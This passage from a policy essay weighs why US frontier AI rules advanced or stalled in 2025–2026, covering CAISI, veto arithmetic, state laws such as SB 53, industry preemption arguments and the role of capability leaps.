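Whether technical work survives a change of government seems to depend on whether the new government can use it, as well as on how little attention it attracts. Under the Trump administration, CAISI lost the word "safety" from its name but kept most of its functions. This supports the common idea that quiet technical work survives a hostile government, but the administration may not have been hostile to the work itself. Its science adviser wanted CAISI written into law, and tests of Chinese models served the administration's aims. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, also did quiet work, but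 it had not held a public meeting under Trump by February 2026.

A lack of political conflict also has a drawback. CAISI took on more subjects and partners but gained no power over developers, which Schmitter would call spill-around. Obernolte argued in January that it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The committee's bill would solve that problem by making CAISI permanent, but CAISI's advice would still not be binding.

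The cases give less support to the idea that party division blocks rules. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after Democrats had passed it, and a Republican White House opposed HB 286, which a Republican had written. In both cases, one influential office stopped a bill that had support across much of the legislature. Committees can also delay rules for reasons unrelated to party. After the midterms, some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting that Lau and colleagues cite.

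Division between the parties is more likely to matter in the new Congress. If every Democrat in the Senate supports a bill, it still needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made the same point after the election. If Trump vetoes the bill, Congress needs 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives to override him. Even if no Democrat defects, that requires 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one, so the industry's campaign money could still be effective after a bad election.

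At the state level, Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois, so these states could pass frontier AI laws without Republican votes. In the midterms, Democrats took full control of six more states. National political division could therefore move technical content into state law instead of blocking it, which would make federal preemption even more valuable to companies that want a single set of rules.

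A third proposal, that shared alarm leads to law when a technical template already exists, had not held for frontier AI by early December 2026. Solender notes that Congress most often cooperates across parties during crises, and cites the 2022 gun safety law. In autumn 2026 legislators had both the alarm and several suitable templates, including Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill from the previous year. Templates can shorten drafting, but no frontier AI law had passed because the Speaker controlled the House agenda and the president opposed new rules.

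The progress of a Senate bill on data centres suggests that high salience can speed up legislation when the parties' voters share a concrete complaint and both sides get something from the text. The bill, introduced in September by a group of senators, would direct the energy regulator to protect electricity customers from data centre costs. Voters in both parties pay electricity bills. The bill would also change federal permits, which gave supporters of construction a reason to back it. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, which still needed a final vote.

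Companies may also accept rules if they helped draft them or if the rules replace stricter ones. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which largely matched its own practice, fits this well. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. But the industry is divided. Companies with established safety teams may find an audit rule cheap to comply with, while investors in younger companies worry that it will be extended later, and the two election networks took opposite sides.

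Trade groups argue for replacing state rules mainly on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mainly on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 131 became law. Complying with these laws is a real problem for companies operating nationally, but few state laws concern frontier models.

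Trahan's change to floor preemption will help show which of the two reasons better explains company support. If the developers that liked the July version still support the bill, they probably accept its audits and reports on their merits, or at least expect something worse without them. If they abandon it, they mostly wanted to override the states. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version, which suggests that even its stronger preemption had not won over the whole industry.

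### Whether leaps in capability explain the change

The strongest rival explanation is that AI models became frightening, and that party politics and prepared texts made little difference. The White House's change of position is good evidence for this. In February 2026 it opposed a Utah law that mainly required disclosure, but by early May it was considering requiring government clearance before some models could be released. Anthropic released Mythos between those dates, while the president and his party stayed the same and the state templates already existed.

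Capability therefore best explains the timing of the White House's change. But the final order was voluntary, and the administration continued to oppose binding state rules. Officials' views about competition with China and about who should regulate still limited their response.

The earlier cases are hard to explain this way. California passed SB 53 and the Senate rejected the moratorium months before Mythos and about a year before the break-ins. Other governments knew about the same capabilities in 2026 and responded differently. Britain proposed incident reporting without a licensing law, while the EU postponed its high-risk duties in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. A change that reached every government at once cannot by itself explain why some acted and others delayed.

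Utah's bill and the federal drafts define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue. As with the compute threshold, they reused a figure that California had already negotiated. Model capability also cannot explain this choice of text. A model that finds software flaws gives legislators a reason to act on cyber security, but not to choose that revenue figure.

Public alarm is also only partly a reaction to what models can do. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and AI systems that "no one asked for". Voters who fear for their jobs or object to the construction of a data centre may elect legislators who regulate frontier models, although neither complaint depends on an evaluation. Technical experts' proposals could then become law because of anger about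 a different part of the industry.

A 2027 without a major break-in would help to separate these explanations. If models improve steadily that year and Congress still passes audit requirements with Republican votes, organised support and ready-made bill texts probably mattered more than fear. If the bills stall until the next attack and then move within weeks, the capability explanation will look much stronger. The veto complicates the test, because either route could persuade Congress to pass a bill without producing the 67 Senate votes needed to override it.
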